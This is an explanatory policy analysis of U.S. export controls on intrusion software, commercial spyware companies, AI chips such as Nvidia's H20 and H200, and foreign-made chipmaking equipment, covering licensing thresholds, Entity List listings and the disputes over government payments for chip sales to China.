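Private recipients face fewer limits. ACE covers exports to them everywhere outside groups D:1, D:5, E:1 and E:2. In D:1 and D:5 countries, it covers intrusion tools for four kinds of favored user (subsidiaries of U.S. companies, financial firms, insurers, and civil health institutions). Other private recipients there qualify only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The limits on private users do not apply to deemed exports, so a lab in Boston can now usually share a tool with a Chinese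 graduate student, unless the student is acting for a government. This addresses one of the main complaints made in 2015.

The final test applies to every recipient. An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of information or a system without authorization from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The wording has no exemption for police with a warrant. A company selling phone spyware to the police of a close U.S. ally therefore seems to need a license.

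The same test restrains network surveillance much less. A state telephone company can authorize monitoring of its own network, and ACE does not require the consent of the people whose messages cross that network. ACE also has no separate human rights test, although human rights abuses were the original reason for the Wassenaar entries.

### Three sales of a testing tool

Suppose a U.S. company sells a penetration-testing tool that has no encryption, so 4D004 applies. A bank in Frankfurt wants to use the tool to test its own network. The company can send it without applying to BIS because Germany is in none of the restricted groups and the bank has authority over the network it will test. Under the 2015 proposal, the company would have needed a license.

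A private video game developer in Shenzhen orders the same tool for the same purpose. China is in D:1 and D:5, and a game developer is not a favored user. BIS says in its FAQs that a customer's wish to improve its security does not alone qualify a sale for the exclusions for disclosure and incident response. The seller needs a license unless the developer's security team will use the tool to deal with an actual flaw or attack.

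Even a state-owned Chinese bank could receive the tool under ACE, because the definition of a government user has excluded all the favored users, including banks, since May 2022. The seller would still have to check the Entity List and watch for signs of misuse.

The third order comes from the Israeli police. The 2021 rule places Israel in groups D:2 to D:4, so the police are a restricted government user, and the company needs a license to sell them the tool regardless of how they plan to use it. Israel's national incident response team could receive it under a narrow exception for dealing with attacks. A private Israeli company could usually buy it too, because Israel is in neither D:1 nor D:5.

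BIS says that running testing software on a U.S. server against a client's network abroad is not an export, and that the EAR do not control services. An American tester can therefore run the software remotely for a foreign client even when sending the client that software might require a license.

### The estimated burden

BIS expected the rule to cost exporters $2,520 a year in paperwork. BIS based this estimate on existing codes that the rule affected. Companies had reported 980 shipments worth $39.1 million under those codes in 2020. Of these, 120 shipments worth about $1.9 million had gone to countries in Country Group D:1 or D:5, and BIS assumed that all 120 would need a license.

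The new codes had no export records, so BIS estimated the number of affected shipments indirectly. It started with $55.7 billion in exports of telecommunications, computer and information technology services in 2019 and assumed that 12.1 percent of them were subject to license requirements. Assuming an average value of $40,000 per shipment, it arrived at about 168,000 shipments. BIS estimated that 0.6 percent of them (1,010) would qualify for ACE and 0.03 percent (50) would need a license, but did not show how it had reached those percentages. It then calculated the cost of 170 applications at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour.

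The result covers only the time it takes to fill in application forms. It leaves out legal fees, the work of classifying products and checking who owns or employs a customer, and the sales companies lose while they wait for a license. The shipment records also generally miss software and know-how sent electronically, which had been Google's main concern in 2015. However, some of the 120 shipments may have gone to banks and other favored users, and these would not need a license.

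One commenter called the estimate far too low, but none offered another. The estimate is hard to check against what happened. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, argues that governments need to collect data on applications, approvals and denials and make it accessible before anyone can properly assess the Wassenaar controls.

### Spyware companies on the Entity List

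A U.S. license requirement for hacking tools does little to restrict spyware that a foreign company develops and sells from abroad. Israel, where several well-known spyware companies are based, is not a member of Wassenaar. It has adopted similar controls in its own law, but Korzak notes that its controls on intrusion software are less strict. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, cites Natalia Krapiva of the campaign group Access Now, who says Israel has approved sales of the spyware Pegasus to countries including Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda.

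The United States could still restrict what such companies bought from American suppliers. In November 2021, about two weeks after publishing the hacking-tool rule, BIS added four companies to the Entity List. Two were the Israeli companies NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, and Candiru, and the others were in Russia and Singapore. The Commerce Department accused NSO of supplying spyware that governments used against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The listing restricted the companies' access to U.S. technology and their work with American security firms and researchers. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported that BIS would presumptively deny license applications for exports to NSO and Candiru.

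In July 2023 BIS listed four companies connected with another spyware product, Predator. They were Intellexa S.A. in Greece, Intellexa Limited in Ireland, Cytrox Holdings in Hungary and Cytrox AD in North Macedonia. The official reason was "trafficking in cyber exploits", according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover these companies' subsidiaries.

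The Entity List does not prohibit foreign governments from buying a listed company's spyware or freeze the company's money. Alongside the list, the Biden administration issued an executive order in March 2023 restricting the U.S. government's own use of commercial spyware, and it imposed visa bans and financial sanctions on people in the spyware business.

### NSO's attempts to get off the list

A listed company can ask for removal if it shows that it has stopped the conduct that led to the listing. The committee of officials that handles additions also reviews these requests, according to DAWN, an advocacy group that opposes NSO's removal. NSO has campaigned hard to be removed. Panagiotopoulos counted at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024, though some of that was spent before the listing.

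In May 2025 U.S. officials said the Trump administration would not seek NSO's removal from the list, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). NSO then changed owners and leaders. A group of investors led by Hollywood producer Robert Simonds moved to take over the company, and in November 2025 NSO announced that David Friedman, a former U.S. ambassador to Israel and a longtime associate of Trump, would become chairman. The chief executive stepped down in early 2026.

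New shareholders alone would not take NSO, an Israeli company, off the Entity List, but Panagiotopoulos suggests that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the list covers only foreign companies. NSO was still listed in March 2026, and BIS removed no one in the first half of that year, according to Miller & Chevalier. In May, Representative Summer Lee demanded a briefing from the Commerce Department on the American takeover of NSO and the department's communications about the company.

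In December 2025 the Trump administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, a decision separate from the Entity List. Two months later a Greek court convicted four executives linked to the company, including its founder, Tal Dilian, over the use of Predator (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*). According to Techdirt, some lawmakers asked the Commerce Department in September 2026 to add Appin, an Indian company accused of hacking for hire, to the Entity List.

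### Did listing work?

The listing seems to have hurt NSO's business. Stars and Stripes reported that it had "significantly dented" the company's finances, and Rep. Summer Lee's office described a severe financial decline after the listing. NSO's long campaign to get off the list also suggests that being on it harms the company. None of this shows how much revenue NSO lost, and there is even less evidence about the effects on Candiru and Cytrox.

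The listing's effect on NSO is also hard to separate from the effects of other events. The 2023 executive order made it much harder to sell spyware to the U.S. government. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on 1,400 users in 2019, and in 2025 a federal judge ordered the company to stop using WhatsApp's systems and to pay $4.4 million. In October 2026 the judge declined to hold NSO in contempt over alleged new attacks, finding WhatsApp's evidence insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

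NSO's Pegasus spyware remained in use after the U.S. listed the company. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 confirmed by Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group. Because spyware is built to avoid detection, the few confirmed cases are a poor guide to how often governments use it.

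Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company operates the infrastructure that delivers its Pegasus spyware and monitors its customers' systems (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO has long maintained that only its customers operate Pegasus. If Amnesty is right, NSO continually needs equipment and technical help, so losing American suppliers should hurt it more than it would hurt a company that sells a program and provides no further service.

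The evidence that listing moved the trade elsewhere is weaker. Korzak warns that spyware companies can easily escape license requirements by moving offices and operations to another country. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in the industry across 42 countries, but a map from a single year cannot show which of them moved because of a listing. Intellexa and Cytrox already had companies in four countries when BIS listed them.

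## How chips are measured and licensed

BIS decides which AI chips to control mainly by numerical scores, while its entries for hacking tools describe what the software does, so exporters and officials can disagree about what those entries cover. A chipmaker can calculate a product's score from its data sheet and see whether the product needs a license for a given country. It can also design a product that scores just below the limit, as Nvidia has done repeatedly.

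### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The U.S. government had restricted computer exports by speed before. In the 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 a company needed a license to sell a computer rated above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in about 50 countries, including China and Russia. For military buyers in those countries, the threshold was 2,000 MTOPS.

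Like the key-length limits on encryption, these limits became outdated. In 1999 the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the controls, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The government raised the limits several times, and by early 2002 the main one stood at 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. Buyers could also link many slower machines to get the performance of a controlled one. BIS replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

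### The October 2022 test

The chip controls began with letters to individual companies. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and AMD, the main U.S. designers of AI chips, that they needed licenses to sell their most powerful products to China and Russia. Nvidia's letter covered the A100, the newer H100, and any future chip that matched the A100 both in speed and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter.

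In October BIS turned the letters into a general rule by adding a new entry, ECCN 3A090, to the control list. The entry covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 GB/s.

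The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one. Within weeks it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Slower connections hinder training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but each chip still calculated about as fast as the original. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 legally for about a year.

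### TPP and performance density

In October 2023 BIS removed the test of connection speed and introduced two new measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

"MacTOPS" is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and running an AI model consists mostly of these operations. Data sheets count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised speed by the bit length. Chips usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so either bit length gives about the same TPP.

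Some advertised speeds assume the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which doubles the figure. BIS does not count this gain. When measuring a chip's area, it counts only the pieces of silicon that do the processing and use the transistor designs found in advanced chips. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older transistor designs.

The October 2023 version of ECCN 3A090 covers a data center chip that meets any row of this table:

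| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS presumptively denied applications to export paragraph a chips to China. Paragraph b covers weaker chips, which a company could send there under a license exception if it notified BIS 25 days ahead and BIS did not object. The entry excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

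The density test stops designers from avoiding the TPP threshold of 4,800 by splitting a powerful processor into several smaller ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimeters would have a density of 10, so four such chips would all fall under paragraph a.

Published specifications for the data center versions of three Nvidia chips give the following results:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
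|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 with the zero-skipping feature. Without that feature, the rate is half as high, or 989.5 trillion, so the chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold in paragraph a. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP and performance density are identical.

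Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the limit of 2,400 in paragraph b, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the last row would apply. Nvidia reached these figures by disabling most of the computing units on the H100's silicon. The chip's area stayed the same, so its density fell along with its speed.

BIS has since changed the entry and the rules around it, but has kept the formula for TPP. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2025, under President Joe Biden, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, and BIS stopped enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier.

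### What TPP leaves out

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. But TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 does that faster than the H100.

The speed at which a chip reads its memory matters when it runs a finished model. Suppose the model's 70 billion weights, at 8 bits each, take up 70 gigabytes. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights for each token. An H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can write faster for a single user. The arithmetic for those 57 tokens uses less than 3 percent of the H20's processing speed. Companies usually serve many users at once, so one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. Processing speed then matters more, and the H100 regains its advantage. The H20 is also much slower at training,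 but it is a far better chip than its TPP suggests.

TPP also measures only a single chip, so it doesn't account for buyers linking several weaker ones. About seven H20s have the same TPP as one H100, and because BIS no longer tested connection speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. The government had the same problem in the 1990s with buyers who linked slower machines. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power addresses it by counting the total TPP of a data center, with a threshold of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s.

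### The H20, from license requirement to revenue share

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement directly on the company, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. AMD faced a similar requirement for its China chip, the MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for H20s and parts it could no longer use.

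Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the policy lasted three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal with China over rare earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell China enough chips, though not the best ones, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

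In August President Donald Trump confirmed that the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. The government does not seem to have collected the money. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that the company had disclosed in its financial filings that the government expected a share, but had paid nothing (Bardella (2026), in *THE AGENDA*). The sales also brought in little revenue, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

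### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that "25%" would go to the United States. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case license review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200, one of the rule's two examples, is well below both limits. The other, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,918 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS apparently set the limits to fit it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

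In the rules for China, memory bandwidth formally matters only in how BIS reviews license applications. Unlike with the 3A090 limits, a company gains little by designing a new chip just below the 2026 limits, because the rule's summary restricts the review policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

A limit on quantity has the same effect. The total TPP of a product that a company exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to U.S. customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. A company that had shipped a million units in the United States could export 500,000. A chip made only for China could not be exported there under this limit because it would have no U.S. sales.

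The applicant must protect factory capacity for U.S. customers and certify that exports will not delay any of their orders for its advanced chips. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or get remote access to them. The applicant must give BIS the names of intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other countries. A Chinese buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application.

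The independent laboratory that tests the chips must confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. It may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS will presumptively deny an application to ship the same H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. It will also presumptively deny an application to ship the chip to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, even if that company could get the chip in China.

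TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, but the BIS rule requires chips for China to enter the United States first, which allows the government to tax them as imports. The tariff is 25 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The rule itself does not mention the tariff or any other payment.

Nvidia helped shape the conditions for selling its chips to Chinese buyers. Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, reports Teter's testimony that a senior Commerce Department official asked for help working out those conditions. Teter sent a draft to prospective customers and included their edits in a proposal to the government. According to Gooding, in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, two House committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, criticized Nvidia for helping companies such as Alibaba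 negotiate security conditions. Agencies often consult exporters about whether conditions are workable, but it is less common for foreign buyers to edit the safeguards meant to restrain them.

### Licenses, shipments and purchases

License decisions are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Mast used a power in ECRA to publish records on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to export AI chips to China. The companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

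The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on a Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies. Some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. Being on the list does not by itself disqualify a buyer, because the January rule excludes military users as the EAR define them and does not refer to the list.

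Chris McGuire, a former U.S. official, said the figures cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The committee said that every application rated the risk of diversion "low". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

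BIS answered that several agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, but that ratio is little help in judging how well BIS examined the buyers it accepted.

Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centers than BIS approved. As of May 11, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants companies to rely less on American technology and now decides on H200 imports case by case.

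ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was understood to have a U.S. allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, which U.S. export rules treat as part of China, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from unnamed sources quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

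Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would come to $4,000 per chip. In October, a server with eight H200s cost about 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times the price a year earlier. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the estimate is too high.

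On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and that its sales forecast included none. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits and have a combined list price of over $35 billion. The companies ordered more than three times as many cards as BIS approved chips in the released records, though each card is less powerful.

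### Payment for licenses

The plan to take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue met two legal objections. ECRA provides that "no fee may be charged" in connection with a license application, and the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied that clause to a harbor charge on exported cargo. The government called the charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that it was a tax because it depended on the cargo's value, not on the services the exporter used. A charge on revenue looks similar because it also depends on the value of the goods sold.

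Nvidia's agreement to pay is not a very convincing defense of the export fee, since the company could not sell the chips without a license. Bardella reports from Teter's testimony that Nvidia itself thought ECRA and the Constitution barred such fees.

The administration used an import tariff for the H200 instead. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said officials devised the tariff after Teter warned that direct payments lacked a legal basis (The Intellectualist, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*, 2026). Meeks called the arrangement a workaround (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026).

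The tariff is easier to defend in court, because the ban on export taxes does not cover imports and U.S. law lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. But these chips enter the United States only to be exported again, and the government normally refunds most of the duty when an importer exports the same goods. If it keeps the money, a court could conclude that the tariff is effectively an export tax. The companies that pay the tariff are the obvious plaintiffs, but they may not sue because they wanted the licenses.

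Trump argued that the country should get something in return for permission to sell. Teter testified that the stated reason for the H200 payment was to bring more money into the Treasury, and that Trump had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how different percentages would affect sales. Huang testified that Trump first asked for 50 percent and Huang countered with 15 (Taylor, 2026, *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal*). In the rule itself, BIS justified the new policy by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

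This kind of bargaining is hard to reconcile with a system that Congress created to protect national security. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce whatever help the H200 would give the Chinese military, and if the chip would give none, there is little reason to require a license. The 25 percent tariff may reduce sales somewhat by raising the price, but the administration did not choose that rate by estimating the effect. The better argument for the policy is that sales keep Chinese developers using American chips and slow the growth of Chinese competitors. But that argument does not depend on a payment, and it remains largely untested because China has limited imports.

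The amount collected is also unclear. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in $600 million. Taylor, a critic of Trump, puts the total at up to nearly $1 billion, which would require almost $4 billion of taxed chips. Taylor also writes that the administration has not accounted for the money.

Some members of Congress want a veto over such sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance Mast's AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the country against China. The Senate Banking Committee, which is also examining the licenses,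 has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

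## Control over foreign-made chips and chipmaking equipment

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but most are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, a "foundry" that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC relies on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Most of the world's advanced chips are not shipped from the United States, so BIS controls them mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which it first used on a large scale against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

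### Huawei and the foundries

In May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, after U.S. prosecutors accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. Suppliers needed a license to sell Huawei anything subject to the EAR. But this requirement did not cover the advanced phone chips that Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, developed and TSMC made, because those chips were not subject to the EAR.

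A foreign-made product bound for China generally came under the EAR if controlled U.S. content made up more than 25 percent of its value. TSMC concluded that its chips were below that limit. Its factories used many American machines, but production equipment did not count toward a chip's U.S. content. The direct product rule of the time was based on how a product was made, but it covered only products sensitive enough for national security controls, which ordinary phone chips were not. TSMC therefore kept supplying Huawei, which accounted for about 14 percent of its revenue that year.

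In May 2020 BIS wrote a direct product rule specifically for Huawei and its listed affiliates. Foreign factories whose essential equipment came from U.S. technology, which included practically every advanced foundry, needed a license to supply chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and had until mid-September to ship chips already in production.

Huawei could still buy finished chips that other companies had designed, such as the phone processors of Taiwan's MediaTek. In August 2020 BIS dropped the condition that Huawei had to have designed the chip. Sellers now needed a license whenever Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the end user, or when the chip would go into something Huawei made or ordered. MediaTek, for example, needed a license to sell Huawei a processor that it could sell to another Chinese phone maker without one.

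The U.S. chip industry's trade association complained that the August change was abrupt and would disrupt ordinary commercial sales. BIS later licensed some of those sales, including sales of older phone chips by the American company Qualcomm. China had announced its own blacklist, the "unreliable entity list", two weeks after the 2019 listing. In January 2021 it issued rules that let its commerce ministry forbid compliance with foreign laws that reach too far beyond their own borders. A company with business in both countries could therefore face penalties in one country for obeying the other's laws.

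BIS has reused the Huawei model several times. In October 2022 it wrote a direct product rule for advanced chips in general. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope, so a data center chip from a Taiwanese foundry can be subject to the EAR wherever it is shipped.

### Tools, spare parts and engineers

BIS imposed controls on chipmaking in October 2022 partly because a country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, according to its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

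Besides listing certain machines, the 2022 rule created an end-use control. Exporters need a license to send anything subject to the EAR, even an EAR99 item such as a wrench, if they know it will help make chips at an advanced factory in China. BIS counted a factory as advanced if it made logic chips, which do the calculating, of the "16/14 nanometer" generation or newer; flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells; or DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or less.

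BIS also restricted what "U.S. persons" may do for these factories. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies, and the restriction applies even if every item involved is foreign. An American engineer employed by a Dutch company may need a license to repair a Dutch machine in Wuhan. That October, ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. U.S. toolmakers also pulled engineers out of Chinese factories. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so losing the engineers can hurt a factory sooner than losing access to new machines.

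The rule also affected foreign companies with factories in China, notably South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS gave these companies standing permissions so the factories could keep running. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three facilities in China from the program that provides such permissions, according to Miller & Chevalier, so their suppliers have since needed licenses.

Moving the final assembly of a machine abroad does not necessarily free it from U.S. control. The American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials shifted some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS put a customer on the Entity List. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work in Korea made the machines foreign and therefore subject to the de minimis rules. Their test came from customs law and does not appear in the EAR, and BIS treated the machines as American. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary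 agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the law allowed.

### The Netherlands and Japan

The 2022 controls left a gap because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon could still sell China many of the machines that American companies no longer could. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept those out of China since 2019, but China could still buy ASML's next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can also make advanced chips.

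In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished agreement. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list from July, and the Dutch began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September. Neither government named China as the target or copied the U.S. restriction on what U.S. citizens may do.

Before the agreement, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had argued that his company had already made its sacrifice by giving up EUV sales to China, while American companies had benefited from selling other equipment there. The long lead time weakened the new controls because Chinese factories could take delivery of machines before the controls took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

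In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over exports of some older ASML machines to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any U.S. content. It exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself. The Dutch government brought the ASML models under its own licensing in September 2024, and so took the decisions back from BIS.

China responded with controls on raw materials. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule, it announced that exporters would need licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium.

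### Memory and equipment in December 2024

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of chips. In December 2024, BIS added HBM to the control list in a new paragraph of 3A090, which the direct product rule for advanced chips also covers. Shipping Korean-made HBM to China therefore requires a U.S. license.

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a license if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. For a stack that delivers 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimeters, the figure comes to roughly 7. BIS said all HBM then in production exceeded the limit. It allowed some sales of slower stacks under a license exception, with conditions meant to stop buyers from using the memory for Chinese AI chips. Memory already packaged with a processor takes the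 processor's classification, so H20 buyers still got the HBM inside the chip.

The same rule created two direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. One covers specified machines going to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The other covers a wider range of equipment for 16 companies that BIS had marked on the Entity List because they supported, or could support, China's production of advanced chips. A foreign-made machine can meet the product test by containing a chip made with U.S. technology, as nearly every modern machine does.

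BIS exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The exemption gives governments a strong reason to adopt their own controls, but it also means that two U.S. allies selling the same machine can face different rules.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a new license exception permits limited exports to less advanced factories under strict conditions. The December rule defined advanced DRAM factories using figures from an industry roadmap, a theoretical model that did not match what factories made. BIS corrected the definition in January 2025, raising the maximum cell size from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowering the minimum density, which brought more factories under the controls.

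On December 3, the day after the rule took effect, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also threatened to penalize anyone in a third country who passed the Chinese materials on to the United States, much as BIS controls reexports. In November 2025, during a trade truce, China suspended the ban for about a year.

### What a foundry has to check

The direct product rule only works if a foundry knows what it is making and for whom. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC had supplied a matching chip to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other organizations in China and Singapore to the Entity List.

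BIS published new requirements for foundries the same week in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It warned that a designer might misrepresent a chip's classification to get around the controls, and called this risk "not hypothetical".

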